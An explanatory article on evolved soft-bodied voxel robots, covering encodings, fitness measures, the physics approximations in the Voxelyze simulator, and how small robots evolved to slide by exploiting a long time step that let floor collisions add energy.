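# Unexpected strategies of evolved soft-bodied and voxel-based virtual robots

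## What are evolved soft-bodied and voxel-based robots?

A soft-bodied virtual robot is a simulated creature whose whole body can stretch, squash and bend, like an octopus arm. Researchers usually build these bodies from voxels, which are small elastic cubes each made of one material, or model them as a mass-spring lattice, in which springs or flexible beams connect a set of point masses. An evolutionary algorithm, rather than an engineer, designs the robot. It starts with random bodies, scores how well each one moves in a physics simulator, and over many generations keeps, copies and randomly alters the best-scoring designs. Some of the resulting robots look like animals, while others move in ways nobody planned, and researchers then have to work out why they score so well.

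### How a program breeds a robot

Evolution does not need living things. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolved programs and creatures, points out at the start, it happens wherever replication, variation and selection come together. A computer program can provide all three by copying a design, changing the copy at random and deleting the designs that score badly.

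Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution Gym*, describe a plain version for flat robots on a small grid:

1. The program fills the grid with random materials, and does so again and again until it has a population of robots. Each body must be in one piece and must contain at least one voxel that can move.
2. It runs every robot in the simulator and records a score.
3. It keeps the top x% and discards the rest. At the start x is 60, and it falls gradually towards 0 over the run, so that selection grows harsher.
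4. It picks survivors at random and copies them, giving each voxel in the copy a 10% chance of changing to another material. A voxel can also appear or vanish, so the outline of the body changes too.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new population.

The amount of work in step 2 depends on the project. Evolution Gym trains a new controller for each body by trial and error before recording its score. In most of the older three-dimensional work, the muscles follow a fixed clock, and the gait depends on which materials the body has and where they are.

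Evolutionary search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved populations of 30 robots for 1,000 generations, or about 30,000 trials per run. Each position in their 10 × 10 × 10 grid could hold one of four materials or nothing, so there were 5¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill it. Testing every design is practical only for very small bodies. In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) used a 2 × 2 × 2 grid with three options per position, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 designs. They simulated all of them in 58 hours of processor time, so they didn't need evolution.

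### What the score measures

The number by which the program ranks designs is their fitness. For walking robots it is nearly always the distance travelled, and Kriegman and colleagues write it as

F = √((xₜ − x₀)² + (yₜ − y₀)²)

Here x₀ and y₀ are the horizontal coordinates of the robot's centre of mass at the start, and xₜ and yₜ are its coordinates at the end. A robot that finishes 3 cm from its start along one axis and 4 cm along the other scores 5 cm. Height and direction do not count. A robot that walks a long way and returns to its starting point scores zero.

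Small choices in how distance is measured matter a lot. A tall body can gain distance by falling over, so Kriegman and colleagues let each design settle under gravity for a quarter of a second before recording its starting point and switching on its muscles. Cheney and colleagues measured distance from the start of the simulation to the end of ten muscle cycles. In some runs they also multiplied the distance by a penalty. When the penalty was on voxels, for example, a robot that filled 400 of its 1,000 positions kept 1 − 400/1000 = 0.6 of its distance, which gave lighter bodies an advantage.

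The formula uses two snapshots, so how the body moves between them doesn't affect the score. A gallop, a roll and a slide that depends on a programming error all get the same score if they end at the same spot.

### Materials and muscles

Cheney and colleagues evolved robots from four materials, each shown in a different colour. Green voxels are muscle, and their volume changes by 20% in a regular cycle. Red voxels do the same but shrink while the green ones swell. Light blue voxels are soft and passive, and bend only when their neighbours push or pull them. Dark blue voxels are also passive but much stiffer, like bone. Later studies used the same materials and colours, including *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021).

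Engineers call this swelling and shrinking volumetric actuation. The simulator changes the resting distance between a muscle voxel and its neighbours, and elastic forces then push the voxels apart or pull them together until they reach it. Evolution Gym's robots are two-dimensional, and each actuator changes along only one axis, horizontal or vertical, to between 0.6 and 1.6 times its resting length. The 2019 robots of Kriegman and colleagues could swell by up to 90% of their resting volume but could not shrink below it. The researchers left out shrinking because real silicone cubes buckle under compression, which is hard to simulate.

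To travel, a robot whose muscles all expand in sync needs an asymmetry in its shape or muscle placement, so that it pushes harder against the floor on one side than the other. Among the 6,561 small designs, the solid block of eight muscle voxels scored zero because all eight expanded at the same moment and the block pulsed in place. It is hard to guess which asymmetric body will travel furthest, even with only eight voxels, and this is a large part of the reason for using a search to find it.

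### Two ways of writing down a body

An evolutionary algorithm alters a description of a robot's body rather than the body itself, and the form of that description (the encoding) has a large effect on what evolution can produce.

A direct encoding has a separate set of genes for every voxel. In the version that Cheney and colleagues tested, each position has one value that determines whether a voxel exists there and four more, one per material, with the highest determining which material is used. A 10 × 10 × 10 robot therefore needs 5,000 values. Mutations change individual voxels without changing their neighbours, so a leg-sized patch of muscle requires many separate favourable changes.

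The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small evolved function that assigns a material to each voxel position. It resembles a neural network, except that its nodes apply different mathematical functions, which in the 2013 work were sine, Gaussian, sigmoid and linear. The network takes a position's x, y and z coordinates and its distance d from the centre, and produces five outputs. One determines whether a voxel exists there. The other four correspond to the four materials, and the voxel again gets the material with the highest output.

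An invented network, simpler than most evolved ones, takes coordinates that run from −1 to 1. Its presence output is 1 − d, where d is the distance from the centre, and a voxel exists wherever that output is above zero. Its green output is sin(πx), its red output is −sin(πx), its light blue output is a Gaussian function of height, exp(−z²), and its dark blue output is z. At the position x = 0.5, y = 0, z = −0.5, the distance from the centre is 0.71, so the presence output is 0.29 and there is a voxel. The green output is 1.0, red is −1.0, light blue is 0.78 and dark blue is −0.5. The voxel is muscle because green is the highest of the four.

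At the mirror position, x = −0.5, the sine changes sign, so the voxel is red. At x = 0, green and red are both zero, so the voxel is light blue. This short formula produces a rounded body with one muscle in front, an opposing muscle behind and soft tissue in the middle. A mutation that doubles the sine's frequency adds bands of muscle across the whole body at once.

Cheney and colleagues evolved their networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very simple networks and adds to them over generations. When a network produced several disconnected lumps, they kept only the most central one. The robots produced by these networks (CPPNs) travelled much further than the directly encoded ones, whose materials still looked randomly scattered at the end of evolution.

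### Why researchers gave up rigid blocks

Karl Sims founded this area in 1994 by evolving virtual creatures made of rigid blocks rather than soft material. They swam, walked and competed in ways that still look lively. Cheney and colleagues began their 2013 paper by observing that, after nearly two decades of faster computers and better algorithms, evolved creatures were not obviously more complex than Sims's. They compared one of his creatures with one from 2011 and found little difference between them.

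"Unshackling Evolution" (2013) proposed two reasons why evolved virtual creatures had not become clearly more complex since Karl Sims's work in 1994. First, most researchers had followed Sims in building bodies from a few rigid elements such as boxes and cylinders, whereas animals combine bone, muscle and soft tissue in almost any arrangement. Second, direct encodings rarely produce regular bodies, and many of the indirect encodings then in use were too regular, unable to repeat a pattern with variations. The paper used soft voxels described by a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) to try to remove both limits.

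Their evidence is stronger on encodings than on softness. They compared CPPNs with a direct encoding in the same simulator, but they ran no rigid robots and acknowledged that they could not compare soft and rigid robots directly. The field had no agreed measure of complexity and they did not propose one, so the ceiling on complexity rests on visual judgement. Soft material alone was also clearly not enough, since the directly encoded soft robots hardly improved in 1,000 generations.

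Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots*, give other reasons to use soft bodies. A soft body can do things that a rigid one cannot, such as settle into uneven ground or squeeze through a small opening. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, point to new printers that could combine hard plastic and very stretchy rubber in one object, which made possible far more designs than anyone could explore by hand. But soft materials are slow and difficult to simulate, and an evolutionary run needs tens of thousands of trials, so the simulators have to trade accuracy for speed.

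### The main platforms

Five platforms account for most of this work, and they differ in what they count as a body.

- **Sodarace** grew out of an online construction kit of 2000 in which people built two-dimensional racers from masses and springs. Queen Mary, University of London, and the digital arts company Soda Creative ran it as a contest between human designers and computer programs, as cs4fn's *Sodarace* explains, and by December 2003 the programs included genetic algorithms, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Humans and computers compete in virtual creature game* (2003). The researchers behind *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) revived it with a language model that rewrote the code describing each racer.
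- **PhysX** is a physics engine for video games, in which Rieffel, Saunders and colleagues evolved soft robot locomotion in 2009, one of the few such attempts that Cheney and colleagues could cite.
- **VoxCad and Voxelyze**, which Hiller and Lipson described in 2012, are a voxel design program and the three-dimensional physics engine inside it; most of the 3D work runs on them.
- **2D-VSR-Sim** is a Java simulator for flat voxel robots that can sense their own movement and the ground. Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *2D-VSR-Sim*, introduced it, and its developers now direct users to a successor, 2D-MR-Sim.
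- **Evolution Gym** offers more than 30 tasks, from walking on flat ground to throwing a box and climbing between walls. It is still in regular use: the researchers behind *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) chose it, with the customary limit of 5 × 5 voxels per robot. Even that small grid allows about 3 × 10¹⁷ arrangements of its five voxel types, including the empty one.

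### Exploits, valid surprises and failed transfers

Odd behavior in an evolved robot may mean several things, and people who retell the stories often fail to distinguish them.

An exploit is a strategy that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulator or the fitness measure. Suppose a bug makes the floor apply friction only to voxels at or above their resting size. After some generations, the best robot is a flat slab that shrinks its underside and glides across the floor. A flaw in the fitness measure can be exploited even when the simulated physics is correct. For example, a tower that topples forward may score well while obeying gravity, but its designers wanted to reward locomotion.

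A valid surprise is an unexpected strategy that breaks no rule the experimenters meant to set. For example, they might hope for a four-legged walker and instead get a robot that swings one heavy tail forward so hard that it drags the rest of the body behind it. This strategy looks absurd, but it is valid because the friction and momentum are right and the robot crosses the floor under its own power, which was the task.

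A design fails to transfer when the physical robot built from it does not behave as it did in simulation. The difference between the two behaviours is called the reality gap. Suppose a simulated robot hops on one springy leg, and its makers cast it in rubber. The rubber warms and softens as it flexes, and after a minute the leg folds. The simulator was incomplete because it did not model heat. But the hopping may not have depended on anything false in the simulator, only on the leg staying stiff, so a stiffer rubber might fix the problem.

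Building a robot therefore cannot by itself show whether its design exploited a simulator flaw, since a sound gait can also fail because of glue, weight or a slippery bench, among other reasons. A better test is to correct the suspected flaw in the simulator and run the same design again. The gliding slab stops moving once the friction code is corrected, while the tail-swinger moves as before. Nobody has yet identified a flaw to correct for the hopping robot, so it counts only as a failed transfer until someone finds one and correcting it makes the simulated score collapse.

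## How does a voxel simulator compute movement, and where does it depart from real matter?

Voxelyze, the physics engine inside VoxCad, computes a robot's movement as a long series of very short updates. In each update it calculates the forces on every voxel from the current positions, then moves all the voxels at once. Hiller and Lipson had to keep it fast enough for automated design, so they gave more computing time to some effects and replaced the real physics of others with simpler approximations.

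Standard engineering software uses finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. This is fast only while the equations stay linear. When a robot bends a lot, its geometry changes, so the equations become nonlinear and the software has to redraw its mesh repeatedly. A mass-spring lattice handles large bends and friction easily but is usually less accurate, and much of Voxelyze's design is meant to recover some of that accuracy.

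### Beams in place of solid material

The engine treats each voxel as a point at its centre that has mass and resists rotation. Beams connect this point to the neighbour on each side. They resist shearing, bending and twisting as well as the stretching and squashing that an ordinary spring resists, so a row of voxels can stick out from a wall without flopping.

The stiffness of a beam when something stretches or squashes it is

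k = EA/l

Here E is the material's Young's modulus (its stiffness, in pascals), A is the beam's cross-section and l is its length. In a lattice of cubes A equals l², so k is E × l. For soft robots the usual modulus is 10⁷ Pa, "like a rubber", according to gpuvoxels' *VXA Tags*, the manual for a later version of the engine that runs on graphics processors. With 1 cm voxels of that material, each beam has a stiffness of 10⁷ × 0.01 = 100,000 newtons per metre, so shortening one by a millimetre takes 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg.

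Where two materials meet, the beam between them gets a combined modulus of 2E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂), as if it were two half-length springs joined end to end, one of each material. If bone is 100 times stiffer than the soft tissue next to it, the beam joining them is only about twice as stiff as a beam within the soft tissue.

The engine uses a version of beam theory that assumes small angles, treating the sine of an angle as equal to the angle itself. The error is 0.5% at 10°, about 5% at 30° and 11% at 45°. The assumption applies to the angle between neighbouring voxels, so a tail of 36 voxels can curl into a full circle with only 10° at each joint. A sharp fold between two voxels is outside the theory's valid range, and Hiller and Lipson acknowledge that accuracy drops there.

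Real rubber also gets thinner as it stretches. Engineers measure this with Poisson's ratio, which is near 0.5 for rubber and near zero for cork. In the 2012 equations, the ratio affects only how the beams resist twisting. The force in a beam depends only on the two voxels at its ends, so pulling a block lengthwise does not make it thinner.

### From forces to movement

The engine adds up the beam forces on a voxel, subtracts its weight from the vertical part, and then updates its momentum P and its position D:

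P(new) = P(old) + F × dt

D(new) = D(old) + P(new)/m × dt

F is the total force, m the voxel's mass and dt the time step. The same two lines, with turning forces and angles, give the rotation. This method, Euler integration, assumes that the force stays constant for the whole step. Hiller and Lipson did not use RK4, a more accurate method that predicts intermediate states before moving anything. They judged that such predictions are poorly suited to very large numbers of voxels and to friction, which sticks and slips abruptly.

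Euler integration lets small errors accumulate, which makes neighbouring voxels jitter against each other. To suppress the jitter, the engine applies a force that opposes the relative velocity of each pair. It first subtracts the movement that the two voxels share, so that the damping does not slow a body that flies or spins as a whole. In Hiller and Lipson's test, the residual error was about seven orders of magnitude smaller with this damping than without it.

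A body made of such heavily damped pairs still wobbles for too long, so the engine can also slow every voxel relative to the ground, as if the creature were moving through a thick fluid. A real robot in a dry room experiences no such drag. The experimenter sets its strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and *VXA Tags* warns that a setting of 0.1 almost freezes the whole simulation.

### Muscles of almost unlimited strength

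Hiller and Lipson treat the changing resting length of a muscle's beams as heat expansion, with a made-up temperature that rises and falls as the clock:

resting length = original length × (1 + ½(α₁ + α₂) × temperature change)

α₁ and α₂ are the expansion coefficients of the two voxels that the beam joins. A coefficient of 0.02 and a swing of 30 degrees, which they used in one test, give a 60% change in length. A muscle voxel next to a passive one, whose coefficient is zero, changes the beam between them by only half as much. No real material expands like this. *VXA Tags* suggests a coefficient of 0.01 to make the movement visible, and puts that of plastics at about 0.0001.

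The beam then pushes with a force equal to its stiffness times the distance it still has to extend, which can be very large. The silicone study by Kriegman and colleagues used 1 cm voxels with a modulus of 10⁷ Pa that swelled by 90% in volume, which lengthens each side to 1.24 cm. If something held two such voxels at their original distance, the beam between them would push with about 240 newtons. The physical cubes were hollow, 1.5 cm wide and inflated to 6 kilopascals, which gives about 1.4 newtons over one face. The simulated voxels expand and contract almost exactly on schedule whatever they have to lift, whereas real pumps and muscles slow down under load.

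To keep neighbouring voxels from shrinking into each other, Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*, reduced the swing of each muscle as its resting length fell. Muscles had their full swing at 1 cm, a third of it at 0.5 cm and none at 0.25 cm.

### Collisions between parts of the body

A simulator must stop a folding robot from passing through itself, but comparing every voxel with every other at every update is very slow. Hiller and Lipson check only voxels on the surface, and only pairs within two voxel widths of each other. They rebuild the list of pairs when a voxel has moved far enough to make it out of date. On a test shape with two clapping arms, these measures raised the speed from 140 to 835 updates per second.

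The engine also skips collision checks between voxels within three lattice steps of each other, on the assumption that the beams keep them apart. If a body folds tightly over that distance, only its beams prevent overlap. Both silicone studies simplified collisions. The shapeshifting study treated each voxel as a sphere, which matches an inflated silicone cube fairly well but leaves out the corners, and the later study placed a temporary beam between two colliding voxels until they separated.

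Hiller and Lipson included collisions to avoid the gross error of a body intersecting itself, and they say the feature is not meant to support scientific conclusions about how two soft bodies interact. *VXA Tags* describes a setting that turns off collisions between voxels to save time, which lets limbs pass through each other.

### A floor as soft as the foot

The floor is a flat plane at height zero that acts like a spring, pushing a voxel upward with more force the further it sinks. A realistic hard floor would be an extremely stiff spring. But the stiffest spring in the simulation limits how long each time step can safely be, so a very hard floor would make every run very slow.

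Hiller and Lipson give the floor, at each point of contact, the same stiffness as the voxel touching it, so the floor is softer under a soft foot than under a stiff one. They accept that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases" but consider the resulting behaviour qualitatively right.

A voxel sinks further when it lands than when it is at rest. *A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change* (2020), a Voxelyze study of a robot with inflatable outer bladders, gives 1 cm beams, a modulus of 400 kilopascals and a density of 3,000 kg/m³, so each voxel weighs 3 grams and its beams have a stiffness of 4,000 newtons per metre. At rest, the voxel sinks by its weight divided by that stiffness, which is a negligible 0.007 mm. If it lands at 1 metre per second without damping, it sinks by about 0.9 mm, or 9% of its width. It sinks deeper if more of the body is pressing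 down behind it.

The floor then pushes the voxel back up like a trampoline. The user sets a damping value, again between 0 and 1, that controls how much of the energy returns. A foot that hits a real hard floor can recover only the energy stored in the foot, but in Voxelyze the floor also stores energy and returns some of it.

### Friction that ignores contact area

Voxelyze follows Coulomb's law of friction. A voxel at rest on the floor stays put until the horizontal force on it exceeds μₛ × N, where μₛ is the coefficient of static friction and N is the force pressing the voxel down. Once it slides, a smaller force of μ_d × N opposes it, where μ_d is the coefficient of dynamic friction. The silicone study set μₛ to 1 and μ_d to 0.5, so a voxel pressed down with 10 newtons needs more than 10 newtons to start moving and 5 to keep going. *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers*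 (2025) used the same values to simulate bending actuators in Voxelyze. The 2020 bladder study set its coefficient to 2.

This law makes walking possible because a robot that takes most of the weight off a foot can move it forward easily while the loaded feet stay in place. Hiller and Lipson demonstrated a four-legged body that walks this way, helped by its head swinging from side to side.

Contact area does not affect grip under the simulator's friction law. Four voxels that carry 2.5 newtons each have the same total grip as one voxel that carries 10. Soft silicone also clings to a surface, and it clings more strongly as the contact area grows. Kriegman and colleagues suggest adding this effect to the model, and they suspect that its absence is why some of their robots moved in the opposite direction once built.

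The engine also needs a rule for when a sliding voxel has stopped. It halts a voxel whose sideways speed is at or below

μ_d × N × dt/m

Friction alone would stop such a voxel within one update, so the rule is sensible when nothing else is pushing. But the formula ignores other sideways forces, so a voxel that the rest of the body is slowly pushing along also stops, and must then overcome the larger static friction to move again. With the silicone study's settings, the threshold speed is 2.2 mm per second for a voxel that carries only its own weight. The threshold is proportional to the time step, which is not a property of any material, so a longer step stops faster-moving voxels.

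### Checks against textbook beams

Hiller and Lipson tested the engine on beams fixed at one end, for which engineers have reliable formulas. They first hung a load of 0.03 millinewtons on the end of a row of 20 voxels, each 1 mm wide with a modulus of 1 megapascal. The textbook formula for how far the tip moves is FL³/(3EI), where F is the load, L is the length, E is the modulus, and I is l⁴/12 for a square beam of width l. It gives 0.823 mm if L is 19 mm, the distance between the centres of the first and last voxels. Voxelyze gave 0.822 mm.

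For a thick beam of 10 × 5 × 5 voxels under a larger load, Voxelyze gave a deflection of 0.538 mm, compared with 0.546 mm from a linear finite element calculation. Hiller and Lipson suspect the linear method is less accurate here because it ignores how the beam's shape changes as it bends.

They then knocked the free end of the thin beam, with damping almost off, and compared its vibration frequencies with the theoretical ones. According to the paper's text, the simulated frequencies were slightly below theory, but in its table they are above it, with the lowest at 404 Hz in the simulation and 389 Hz in theory. The journal version, *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2014), repeats this contradiction between text and table.

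The column headings are probably swapped. According to beam theory, the sixth frequency of a thin beam should be 84.9 times the first. The numbers under "mass/spring" have exactly that ratio, while those under "analytical" have a ratio of 80.2. If the headings are swapped, the simulation is about 4% too low at the first frequency and 9% too low at the sixth.

These are good results for a fast engine, but they cover only part of the physics of a walking robot. The tip of the thin beam moved by about 4% of the beam's length, far less than evolved creatures bend. None of the tests involved the floor, friction, muscles or colliding voxels, and all of them compared the engine with other calculations, not with a physical object.

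### How long a step can be

Euler integration becomes unstable if the time step is too long. Suppose a mass on a spring is released 1 mm from its resting point. The engine applies the spring's initial pull for the whole step, although in reality the pull would weaken as the mass returned. The mass overshoots, and a stronger pull then throws it back even further. With a step of 3/ω, where ω = √(k/m) is the natural frequency of the mass on its spring, the mass moves to 8 mm on the other side, then 55 mm on the original side, then 377 mm on the other side, and a robot made of such springs flies apart.

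Hiller and Lipson prevent this with a rule:

dt < 1/(2πω)

Here ω is the highest natural frequency of any bond in the body. The engine finds it by dividing each bond's stiffness by the mass of the lighter voxel at its ends, taking the square root, and using the highest result. At the longest step the rule allows, a bond needs about 40 updates for one full oscillation. An undamped mass on a spring would stay stable up to a step of 2/ω, more than 12 times longer, so the rule leaves a wide margin. Even so, *VXA Tags* reports that some simulations "exploded" at the recommended step, and the software lets users choose a fraction of it.

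For cubes of one material, the longest time step is about a sixth of the time that sound takes to cross one voxel. The stiffness is E × l and the mass is the density ρ × l³, so ω equals √(E/ρ)/l, where √(E/ρ) is roughly the speed of sound in the material. Stiffer material, lighter material and smaller voxels all shorten the longest step. When Kriegman and colleagues replaced each of their voxels with 27 smaller ones, it fell to a third of its length, so one simulated second would need about 81 times as many voxel calculations.

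### A worked example with published settings

The silicone study used 1 cm voxels and a modulus of 10⁷ Pa, which again give the beams a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. Its time step was 0.000453 seconds. The study gives no density, so we can't calculate the mass that the rule requires.

If a voxel weighs 1 kg, ω is √100,000 = 316 radians per second and the limit is 0.000503 seconds. The published step is 0.9 times that limit. If a voxel weighs 1 gram, close to the 1.2 grams of the real silicone cubes, ω is 10,000 radians per second and the limit is 0.000016 seconds. The published step is then 28 times too long, and more than double even the looser limit of 2/ω. The other two rows of the table use densities stated in the sources, and their limits are calculated from the rule.

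| Settings | Beam stiffness (N/m) | Voxel mass | Longest step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegman and colleagues, assuming 1 kg | 100,000 | 1 kg | 0.000503 |
| Kriegman and colleagues, assuming 1 g | 100,000 | 1 g | 0.000016 |
| *A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change* | 4,000 | 3 g | 0.000138 |
| gpuvoxels, sample settings file | 1,000 | 1 g | 0.000159 |

So if the published stiffness and step are both right, the simulated voxels must have been much heavier than the real ones. The figure of 1 kg is an inference, but the shapeshifting study, from which the silicone study took its settings, also supports it. That study used a step of 0.000151 seconds, which is 0.3 of the limit for 1 kg voxels. Both fractions, 0.9 and 0.3, are round, as one would expect if the researchers set the step as a fraction of the engine's recommendation.

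A cubic centimetre that weighs 1 kg is about 50 times as dense as gold. The extra mass would speed up the simulation by allowing longer time steps. With 1 gram voxels of the same stiffness, the time steps would have had to be 32 times shorter, and the 58-hour search through the small designs would have taken about 1,800 hours.

The extra mass may distort slow gaits less than it seems. Weight and friction are both proportional to mass, so a sliding voxel slows at the same rate whether it is heavy or light, and the simulated muscles can easily lift 1 kg voxels. But heavy bodies sink further into the ground. A 1 kg voxel with another on top sinks 0.2 mm, or 2% of its width, while a pair of 1 gram voxels would sink a thousandth as far.

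### Stable does not mean accurate

The rule keeps the simulation from becoming unstable, for example when a voxel hits the floor. A voxel falling at 1 metre per second moves 0.45 mm in one step of 0.000453 seconds. The engine checks its height only once per step, so the voxel may already be that far below the surface when the floor first pushes back, with a force of about 45 newtons. Over one step, this force slows a 1 kg voxel by only 0.02 metres per second, but it would throw a 1 gram voxel upwards at nearly 20 metres per second, with hundreds of times the energy it arrived with.

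A time step that satisfies the rule prevents that kind of explosion, but it doesn't make the contact correct, because the rule depends only on the stiffness of the beams and the masses they join. The floor is still as soft as the foot, and how far a voxel has sunk into the floor when the floor starts to push back still depends on where the voxel was at the last update. The threshold at which friction stops a sliding voxel also changes with the time step. A simulation can therefore run smoothly for a whole trial while the robot gets part of its movement from errors at the floor, as small voxel robots did when they evolved to slide by vibrating.

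## How did small voxel robots come to slide by vibrating?

While evolving soft robots in VoxCad, Cheney and colleagues found that the best-scoring bodies had shrunk to a few voxels and were sliding quickly across the floor by vibrating. A simulation error powered the vibration. The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies than for large ones, so a small body's lowest voxels could sink into the ground between updates. The engine then pushed the voxels back out, which gave the body energy that had no physical source.

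The account in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is first-hand, as the collection's co-authors include Nick Cheney, Robert MacCurdy, Jeff Clune and Hod Lipson, who together wrote the 2013 paper on evolving voxel robots. The collection lists the case under "unintended debugging", where an evolutionary search exposes a fault in the software, rather than under badly chosen fitness measures. The robots did travel far, as intended, but the way they moved exposed the fault.

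The collection explains the mechanism and the fixes in two paragraphs and a strip of video frames. It gives no time step, speed or voxel count, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from the settings used in other Voxelyze work.

### From a long time step to a sliding robot

The exploit required a combination of errors in the simulated physics and choices that the researchers could have made differently without changing the physics.

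1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how coarsely it could treat each body. It rated bodies with more voxels as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so bodies with few voxels got long ones. This is a flaw in the settings. A long step is a reasonable economy for a body that someone has designed and checked, but here the accuracy of the physics depended on a property that evolution could change.
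2. The experiment accepted bodies of only a few voxels. This is also a flaw in the settings, since nothing about a small robot is physically wrong.
3. Small bodies travelled further, so the algorithm kept and copied them. Selection was working as intended.
4. The lowest voxels moved from above the ground to below it within one step, and the engine detected the collision only afterwards. This is a flaw in the physics. A real foot begins to slow the moment it touches the floor.
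5. The engine answered the floor penetration with an upward force, which returned more energy than the landing had taken from the body. This is the central flaw in the physics, because a real floor can only give back what a foot has put into it.
6. Damping at the floor was too weak to absorb the surplus. This is a flaw in the settings, because the engine already had a control for damping.
7. The body bounced again and again, and the bouncing carried it sideways. This last part is sound physics.

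The robots can move sideways without any further error because grip in Voxelyze depends on how hard a voxel presses on the floor. A vibrating body presses hard at one moment and barely at all the next. If its shape or muscles push it forward while its grip is weak, it advances a little on every cycle. Small toys with a vibrating motor on slanted bristles cross a real table in much the same way. The collection does not describe how the voxel robots got their direction, but any lopsided body could have produced one.

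A single mutation to a CPPN can also shrink a body greatly. If the presence output is 1 minus the distance from the centre, changing the 1 to 0.2 reduces a rounded body of several hundred voxels to the eight at its centre. Cheney and colleagues kept only the most central lump of voxels, so a scattered pattern could also become a very small robot.

The voxel penalty used in some runs would also have favored small bodies, since a ten-voxel robot kept 99% of its distance. It is unclear from the collection whether the vibrating robots evolved under that penalty. In the runs reported in the 2013 paper, robots evolved without a penalty had more voxels than those evolved with one. One would expect the opposite if small bodies had still been an advantage in those runs, so the published robots probably evolved after the repairs or under other settings. This is an inference, because the methods section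 does not give the minimum body size, ground damping or time step.

### Why a long step gives free energy

Simulated objects commonly sink into the ground between updates. Course notes from the University of Illinois give the example of a ball on a rippled slope. One Euler step puts the ball inside the ground, and the program has to correct the penetration. With a good time step, the ball then rocks back and forth in a valley until friction stops it. Problems arise when the correction adds more energy than friction and damping remove.

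*Illustration: a simplified calculation for one mass, not data from the experiment.* A mass m falls towards the floor at speed v. At one update it is just above the surface, so no floor force acts on it, and it travels the full distance v × dt before the next update. It is now at a depth of v × dt and still moving at speed v. A real mass would have slowed on the way down, because pressing into the floor costs energy. The simulated one has paid nothing, yet a floor spring of stiffness k at that depth can return

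k(v × dt)²/2

The kinetic energy of the mass is mv²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the free energy as a share of what the mass brought with it:

k × dt²/m = (ω × dt)²

Here ω is again √(k/m), but k is now the stiffness of the floor spring. The speed cancels out, so the largest possible share is the same for gentle and hard landings. Doubling the step doubles the depth and quadruples the free energy.

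With the settings of the 2019 silicone study and the inferred voxel mass of 1 kg, ω × dt is 0.143. When a voxel lands at 1 metre per second and sinks 0.45 mm in one time step, the spring holds about 0.01 joules, or about 2% of the voxel's 0.5 joules of kinetic energy.

The instructions for a later copy of VoxCAD support the inferred weight. They list settings from the code of another 2019 study by Kriegman, including a density of 1 million kg per cubic metre, or 1 kg per voxel. The person who compiled the list wrote, "Never saw such dense material... but works fine in simulation."

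According to the same instructions, the user sets the time step as a fraction of the longest step the engine recommends, and about 0.01 is suitable for ordinary use. *Module voxelfuse.simulation* (Brauer and Aukes, 2020) documents a tool that prepares models for VoxCad and Voxelyze and sets this fraction to 1.0 by default. For a body made of one material, Hiller and Lipson's rule fixes ω × dt at 0.159 when the fraction is 1.0, whatever the stiffness or mass, so the largest share of free energy follows directly from the fraction.

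| Setting | Fraction of recommended step | ω × dt | Largest share of free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in the VoxCAD instructions | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.00025% |
| Shapeshifting study, 2019 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.2% |
| Silicone study, 2019 | 0.9 | 0.143 | 2% |
| Brauer and Aukes, default | 1.0 | 0.159 | 2.5% |

Above the recommended time step, the share rises quickly, reaching 25% at ω × dt = 0.5, which is still stable for an undamped mass.

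These figures are upper limits, because a mass that starts its step higher above the floor sinks less far before the floor pushes back. Errors also occur on the way out, because the engine holds its last upward push for a whole step even if the mass leaves the floor partway through. The whole bounce can add or remove energy, depending on where the updates fall.

Under Hiller and Lipson's update equations, an undamped mass has a net energy gain or loss over a complete bounce of at most about a quarter of the share in the table, or roughly 0.5% at ω × dt = 0.143. At ω × dt = 0.5, a mass that is at the full depth of v × dt at its first update below the surface leaves with 4.5% more energy than it had on arrival. If it is at a quarter of that depth, it leaves with 4% less.

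Averaged over all possible landing points, the gains and losses nearly cancel, so a single mass bouncing at random would build up little energy. A robot would build up more only by repeatedly landing at favourable moments. This may be why an evolutionary search could find the exploit when an ordinary test might miss it. The muscles repeat the same cycle, so the landings can repeat too, and among thousands of bodies the algorithm keeps those that happen to land at the right moments. The collection doesn't analyse the bounces in this detail, and in a body of several voxels the beams and muscles also exchange energy with the floor.

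Damping at the floor eats into any gain. With a damping ratio ζ between 0 (none) and 1 (enough to stop a bounce altogether), a mass on a damped spring leaves the floor with a fraction

exp(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

of the energy it brought. At ζ = 0.1 it keeps 53%, and even at ζ = 0.01 it keeps only 94%. A gain of 2% could not sustain a bounce against a loss of 6%. So either the floor in Cheney and colleagues' simulator had almost no damping, or ω × dt was well above 0.16, or the muscles supplied much of the energy and the floor only topped it up. The collection's description of a "large, less precise time step" suggests that the step was long, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

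### What the three repairs changed

Cheney and colleagues patched the system in three ways, and each one interrupts the process at a different place.

They increased the damping when a body touched the ground. Voxels could still sink below the floor between updates, and the floor still pushed them out, but the push returned less energy, so the bouncing died away. A real rubber foot does spring back, though, so too much damping makes hopping harder than it should be. The right amount depends on the material. Brauer and Aukes let users set collision damping from 0, which makes collisions perfectly elastic, to 2, with a default of 1.

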